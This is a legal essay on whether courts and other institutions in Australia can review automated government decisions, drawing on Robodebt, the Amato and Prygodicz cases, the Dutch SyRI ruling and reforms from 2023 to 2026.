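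In *R v Murray* (1916), Justice Isaacs described an officer of the Commonwealth as someone the Commonwealth appoints and can remove, who accepts an office and a salary. A computer program cannot accept an office, and later courts have refused to treat companies and other artificial persons as officers. Ng and colleagues conclude that section 75(v) may not cover fully automated decisions, but they see three ways courts might still review them.

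One route to review is to challenge what a human officer does after the automated decision. If a computer records a debt and an official then deducts money from a pension, the applicant can seek an order against the official. This is probably the most dependable route because it needs no new reading of the Constitution, but it becomes less useful if the agency also automates the deductions.

Deeming provisions may also open an automated decision to review. Section 6A attributes the computer's decision to the Secretary, who is a natural person and plainly an officer. The Business Names Registration Act instead attributes it to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the companies regulator, which is a corporation. That wording might satisfy the ADJR Act, which does not require an officer, but leave the constitutional difficulty unresolved.

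The High Court might also interpret section 75(v) to stop governments avoiding it through automation. In *Graham v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Court held a statutory provision partly invalid because it denied judges the information they needed to decide whether the minister had acted lawfully. *Graham* concerned secrecy rather than who counts as an officer, so it supports this reading only by analogy. But it suggests that the Court would be reluctant to let an agency avoid review by removing the people who make its decisions.

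### Grounds for setting a decision aside

Once a court has jurisdiction, the existing grounds of review apply to many faults in automated systems. A decision is irrational if no rational decision-maker could have reached it on the evidence. Huggins points to a 1993 fisheries case in which the Federal Court held delegated legislation invalid because it contained a "statistical fallacy". The same reasoning could apply to a program whose data cannot support its results. But Huggins warns that unreasonableness is hard to prove and that courts treat it as a last resort.

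An official who has a discretion must also be willing to consider the individual case. Suppose the tax office programmed a computer to refuse to waive interest for anyone who had filed late more than twice. The statute allows a waiver in "special circumstances", but the program would refuse one even to a taxpayer who had been in hospital. A court could find that the office had fettered its discretion, meaning that it had bound itself to a rule that allowed no exceptions.

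Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, suggested in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that this doctrine might confine AI to assisting officials in some discretionary matters, for example by flagging files for closer attention. Sales thought automation could be lawful where a person exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority to change the result, and had considered all the relevant data. The lecture concerned English law, and English courts have yet to settle whether a system's output is a "decision" in the relevant legal sense.

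Australian legislation sometimes allows automation to go further. Ng and colleagues note that the Migration Act's provisions were broad enough to let a program apply a "public interest" test when granting bridging visas. The minister told a parliamentary committee that departmental programs did not exercise the minister's personal powers. However, a future government could automate other discretions without changing the Act.

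A decision can also be unlawful because it rests on an irrelevant consideration. If a statute made a benefit depend only on income and assets, a program that reduced payments to people in certain postcodes would be using a factor the statute excluded. To raise this ground, the applicant would have to find out that the program used postcodes.

The rule against bias is less promising. As Huggins explains, it depends on whether the decision-maker had, or might appear to have, a closed mind, and a computer has no mind. Even a successful applicant might only get a new decision by a person, while the agency kept using the same program on everyone else.

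### The Amato orders

*Amato v Commonwealth* is the main Australian example of a successful challenge to an automated scheme. Deanna Amato, supported by Victoria Legal Aid, brought a test case in the Federal Court over a Robodebt demand dated 2 March 2018. The Commonwealth conceded before the hearing, and Justice Davies made orders by consent on 27 November 2019.

The Court declared the demand invalid because the decision-maker could not have been satisfied, on the information available, that Amato owed the debt or that the conditions for a 10 per cent penalty existed. Averaged income alone could not prove a debt, so the demand was irrational in the legal sense. The orders referred to "the decision-maker" but did not cover how far a person had been involved, so the argument about *Pintarich* was not tested.

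Ng and colleagues observe that this was a narrow basis for the result. If a later scheme used reliable payslips for every fortnight, the evidence could support a debt, and *Amato* would not help the person who received the notice. Their point about the arithmetic is reasonable, since a debt based on accurate records may be correct. But the orders did not require the department to explain its calculation or have an official check the result. They were also made by consent in one person's case, and consent orders carry little weight as precedent.

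### Changing the definition of "decision"

Ng and colleagues would amend the ADJR Act so that "decision" includes one that an automated system makes wholly or partly. Parliament could do this in one step, so they prefer it to stating in each statute that people affected by automated decisions can go to court. The case for a single amendment is stronger because the Attorney-General's Department later identified 46 relevant Acts, and because an agency may automate decisions under a statute that does not mention computers.

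The amendment would remove the doubt about human deliberation under the ADJR Act, but an applicant would still have to show a final decision under an enactment. It would not necessarily have helped Pintarich, whose case depended on whether the tax office had exercised a power under a different statute. It also could not change the meaning of "officer" in the Constitution. A general provision deeming every authorised program's decisions to be those of the agency head would be a useful addition, because it would also strengthen the case for review under section 75(v).

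Huggins favours Kerr's flexible approach to what counts as a decision, but also wants legislation. Huggins points out that the majority in *Pintarich* expected a human mental process, while no statute required officials to check what their computers produced. One proposal would require meaningful human involvement in certain decisions. Another would have an independent body audit systems before agencies use them, because Australian federal courts cannot give advisory opinions and must wait for a real dispute.

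Parliament had not adopted the wider definition by November 2024, when the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The department said reform should give people clear ways to seek review, and the existing provisions would continue to operate in the meantime.

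## How far existing law can adapt

Ng and colleagues conclude that Australians can "by and large" rely on existing institutions to challenge many government decisions. But they warn that automation may close off judicial review, "leaving individuals unable to challenge automated decisions by the government".

These statements can be reconciled because the warning is about courts, while the reassurance covers government decisions in general and rests on tribunals, ombudsmen, state anti-corruption agencies and parliamentary committees. A welfare recipient whose case the Federal Court refused to hear could still ask a tribunal to recalculate the debt, complain to the Ombudsman or write to a senator. But Ng, O'Sullivan, Paterson and Witzleb also suggest amending the Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act to make clear that it covers automated decisions, so they were not certain that even the tribunal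 would be open to everyone.

### What the other institutions did about Robodebt

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into Robodebt, was disheartened by the "ineffectiveness" of the Ombudsman, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates the government's legal services. She wrote that none of them had presented "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". The passage is reproduced by APRA (2024), the financial regulator.

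The tribunal came closest. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, summarised the Commission's findings about the tribunal, which Kyrou then headed. Between 2016 and 2022 its members made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaged income to prove a debt, and about 114 accepting it. Hearings at this first level were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The department never appealed against a decision it had lost. Appeals went to a second level, where decisions are usually public, and in May 2018 a recommendation was made not to appeal because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department kept using averaging on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected it.

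In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the 431 decisions. He asked the department to address specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered. Carney held that averaging could not prove a debt. The department found no grounds for an appeal, but did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases.

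A person who won at the tribunal therefore escaped their own debt, while the department raised debts against others in the same way. In 2021 the Federal Court observed that the government could have avoided the hardship if it had "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or appealed to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes this passage in *Learning from merits review*.

Few people got as far as the tribunal. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calculated that only one in 2,000 of the 794,000 unfounded debts reached it. The 545 decisions in Kyrou's speech would make the rate closer to one in 1,500.

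The Ombudsman and a Senate committee both published critical reports in 2017, but the scheme ran until June 2020. According to Carney, the Ombudsman failed to examine whether the debts were lawful, and parliamentary committees lacked the expert submissions and staff to find the legal flaw. A senior official also misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. Canberra Daily reported that the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer that official to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence.

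A Federal Court challenge eventually ended Robodebt, after the institutions in which Ng and colleagues had most confidence had failed to stop it. They had feared that automation might put the courts out of reach. The challenge was slow, however, and Carney compares it with *Green v Daniels* (1977), in which the High Court ruled on the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefits over the summer until the new school year began. That case took only months, before the ADJR Act was in force.

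Ng and colleagues could not have read the tribunal's unpublished decisions, but their first footnote cites a 2019 article in which Carney criticised the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the committees. They should therefore have defended their confidence more fully.

### A rebuilt tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, which Parliament re-established after an earlier government stopped funding it. A panel of senior members can decide cases of wider significance, and most other members must take its rulings into account. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and it must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. Kyrou thought these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017, but he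 accepted that the department could have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle.

Carney agrees that individuals again have adequate ways to correct a wrong decision, but doubts that the new system can correct a faulty scheme. In December 2024 the president referred the first systemic issue to the Council, after a ruling that the department had apparently allocated a person's income to the wrong fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts, and the Council declined to hold an inquiry. Separately, an automated system had been cancelling jobseekers' payments in ways that did not match the legislation. The tribunal did not detect this, but the responsible department belatedly did and paused the cancellations.

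Carney also imagines a lawful program with all of Robodebt's other faults. A court could do little about it, and Carney doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended it under the law before the recent reforms.

### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, had legal authority because Parliament had approved it in 2014 as part of a package of welfare reforms. Its opponents therefore had to challenge the legislation itself.

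The legislation allowed the government to combine 17 categories of data, including tax records, land registry files and vehicle registrations. Software then checked the data against risk indicators. It would detect, for example, that someone received a housing allowance but was not registered at the address. If the results indicated a higher risk of fraud, the system produced a risk report, and the relevant agency had up to two years to open an investigation. The police could request the reports. The government used SyRI only in particular neighbourhoods of four cities, where many residents had low incomes. It did not tell people when the software had classified them as high-risk.

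The indicators were secret. When campaigners asked for them under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that potential lawbreakers would learn which data to concentrate on. This argument has some merit, since a person who knew about the address check could register at the right address. But the secrecy also prevented innocent people from finding out what had made them look suspicious.

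A coalition of civil society groups and activists sued the state in the Hague District Court. The state told the court that SyRI did not use deep learning, a form of machine learning, and did not predict whether a person would commit an offence. The court could not check these claims because the state had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators, even to the judges.

The case depended mainly on article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In its judgment of 5 February 2020, the court accepted that preventing welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology to pursue it. The court then considered whether the legislation fairly balanced that aim against the intrusion into people's lives. It found that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned, even though the report was not meant to have legal effect.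 It also took account of data protection principles, under which a government should be open about how it processes data, use the data only for specified purposes and collect no more than it needs.

SyRI failed in court mainly because it lacked transparency. The legislation did not specify which facts could justify concluding that someone posed a higher risk, so nobody outside the government could verify the results. The court held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance and declared the relevant provisions to have no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

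The Dutch ruling applied to everyone the system might have covered, including people who never knew they had a risk report. Ng and colleagues contrast this with Australian litigation, in which courts usually examine whether a particular decision about one person was lawful. The contrast is less sharp in Robodebt. Deanna Amato's orders concerned one debt, but the same flaw affected every debt that rested on averaging alone, and the scheme ended seven months later. But if Parliament had amended the Social Security Act to let the department treat an average as proof, her argument would have failed, whereas a Dutch claimant could still have relied on article 8.

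A rights ruling has limits too. The Hague court objected to how the SyRI legislation worked, not to data matching in general. The Dutch government said afterwards that it was still looking at how to use algorithms against fraud. A similar system with published indicators and stronger safeguards might survive a challenge.

Hildenbrand (2024), in *Robodebt and Novel Data Technologies in the Public Sector*, argues that data protection law offers too little protection against new technologies in government. Until more specific legislation is passed, Hildenbrand suggests also relying on proper risk assessment by agencies and on the existing human rights laws of Queensland, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory. These laws bind state and territory bodies, so they might help a public housing tenant in Melbourne but not someone disputing a debt with Centrelink.

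### Negligence and the Prygodicz class action

People affected by Robodebt also tried private law, since they had no federal rights to rely on. In November 2019 the law firm Gordon Legal began a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. The applicants argued that legislation did not authorise the debts, that the government had unjustly enriched itself, and that it had been negligent in relying on the system's calculations.

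Ng and colleagues doubt that negligence law can replace human rights. The claimant first has to show that the agency owed a duty of care. A court will consider whether such a duty would conflict with the agency's statutory duties or interfere with remedies such as tribunal appeals. The claimant also has to prove fault, which may be impossible if the agency took reasonable care over a system that later failed unexpectedly.

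Even a careless agency may not have to pay, because negligence law requires a recognised kind of damage. Distress, inconvenience and humiliation are not enough by themselves, though a court can award compensation for them under the European Convention. Ng and colleagues cite an English case in which the House of Lords refused to compensate the estates of two sisters killed in the Hillsborough stadium disaster for the sisters' fear and pain before they died.

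Fault would have been relatively easy to argue over Robodebt, given the warnings officials received in 2014. The requirement of damage was a more serious obstacle, since many recipients suffered mainly from fear and shame. Claimants have occasionally succeeded against the government. In 2016 the Federal Court held that the immigration minister owed a refugee held on Nauru a duty to take reasonable care in arranging a safe and lawful abortion. But the minister had assumed responsibility for one identified person, which is very different from sending letters to hundreds of thousands of people.

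The government settled the class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). An appeal followed over whether the compensation was adequate. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved that settlement on 23 June 2026, as Carney records. The settlements do not establish that the department owed anyone a duty of care, so the doubts about negligence remain. The class action brought people compensation, which judicial review does not normally provide, but the second approval came almost ten years after the automated letters began.

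### General reforms and their progress

Ng and colleagues also propose reforms that would apply across government. They want common guidance for agencies on designing, running and auditing automated systems. They suggest a complaints process for automated decisions, similar to the Australian Human Rights Commission's process for discrimination complaints. They would like Parliament to reconsider a 2009 proposal to amend the ADJR Act so that officials must take Australia's human rights obligations into account.

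The complaints process could help people who would never go to court, although the Human Rights Commission works by conciliation and cannot order an agency to change a system. The human rights amendment would be much weaker than article 8, because an official could consider a person's privacy and still decide against protecting it. The amendment is also hard to apply to full automation, where no official considers the individual case.

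The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed some of the same issues. In recommendation 17.1, it called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. People affected would have a clear path to review, departmental websites would explain the process in plain language, and agencies would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In recommendation 17.2, it proposed that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias. Neither recommendation included a dedicated complaints process or a duty to consider human rights.

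The government accepted both recommendations, but accepting them committed it only to considering reform. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) promised "appropriate oversight" without saying who would provide it. The Commission had also urged the government to repeal the freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents, but the government refused. Carney warns that the crucial details of a future scheme could stay hidden in such documents.

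Work on the legal framework has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. It spoke to 46 individuals and organisations, received more than 40 written submissions, and said it would use them to carry out recommendation 17.1. In 2025 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, complained that the government had still not implemented all the Commission's recommendations (Open Forum, *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*).

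On 20 July 2026 the government named the framework as one of five AI safety priorities and asked the Attorney-General to lead its development, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The five priorities did not include a separate audit body. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill on the subject. The bill cannot pass the House of Representatives without votes from the governing Labor Party, which has a majority.

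Agencies have more guidance than they had in 2020. The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees government technology, has a policy on the responsible use of AI and a standard for the statements agencies must publish about how they use it. Carney cites a February 2026 study that found patchy compliance.

Meanwhile, automation has spread to more difficult decisions. Since November 2025 the health department has required the use of an Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much support older people qualify for. Human assessors collect the data but cannot override the result. When some people asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened, the tool put them in a lower category. iTnews reported that by July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, the Ombudsman was investigating, and the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors depart from the result.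 The lower house had not passed it.

This resembles Carney's imagined program, because the main complaint is that the tool gives bad results, not that the department lacked authority to use it. The Ombudsman and the Senate responded within months, which partly supports Ng and colleagues' faith in them. But at the time of the report, assessors still could not override the tool.

In another 2026 bill, the government proposed letting computers make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. This would help to settle the *Pintarich* question of whether a computer can make a decision. But it would also make it harder to argue that a decision was unlawful because no official had been satisfied of what the statute required.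 Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, said the bill would make automated decisions in the scheme harder to review.

### Controls inside agencies

Ng's 2025 book, *Combatting the Code*, gives more weight to preventing bad systems from the inside. It compares how people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States can challenge automated decisions through judicial review, discrimination law, privacy law and freedom of information. In *Combatting the Code book forum*, a set of online posts about the book, Ng explains that it grew out of Robodebt and similar scandals abroad, and that she wanted to know how things had gone so wrong in countries with "sophisticated checks and balances". The 2020 article had found Australia's checks broadly adequate.

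Ng proposes combining legal and political controls with managerial ones. In the same forum, Huggins singled out the book's emphasis on managerial controls within agencies as taking it beyond external accountability.

Some of the Royal Commission's recommendations show what such controls might look like. A department proposing a new scheme would have to state whether it needed new legislation, and attach any legal advice on the point. The social services department would have three months to get draft legal advice finalised or record why it had not. If these rules had applied when the government was planning Robodebt, ministers would have been more likely to see the 2014 legal advice.

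Internal controls still depend on officials who are willing to use them. Holmes wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on "the will of the government of the day", because leaders set the culture of the public service.

The reviewers in the forum were largely appreciative, but two developed the book's argument differently. Frank Pasquale thought its principles should lead to a stronger requirement. Because chatbots can now simulate reasoning, he would in many cases require a person to explain the decision in response to the applicant's arguments. This would go further than the 2020 proposal for systems to log their own reasons, since a log would not cover arguments the applicant makes later.

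Alexandra Sinclair offered "an alternative account" of how British law deals with automated decisions, arguing that automation has magnified existing ambiguities in administrative law, such as whether a decision requires human thought and how far judges should defer to a model's predictions. Agencies can write internal rules about how staff use a model, but only courts or parliaments can settle those questions.
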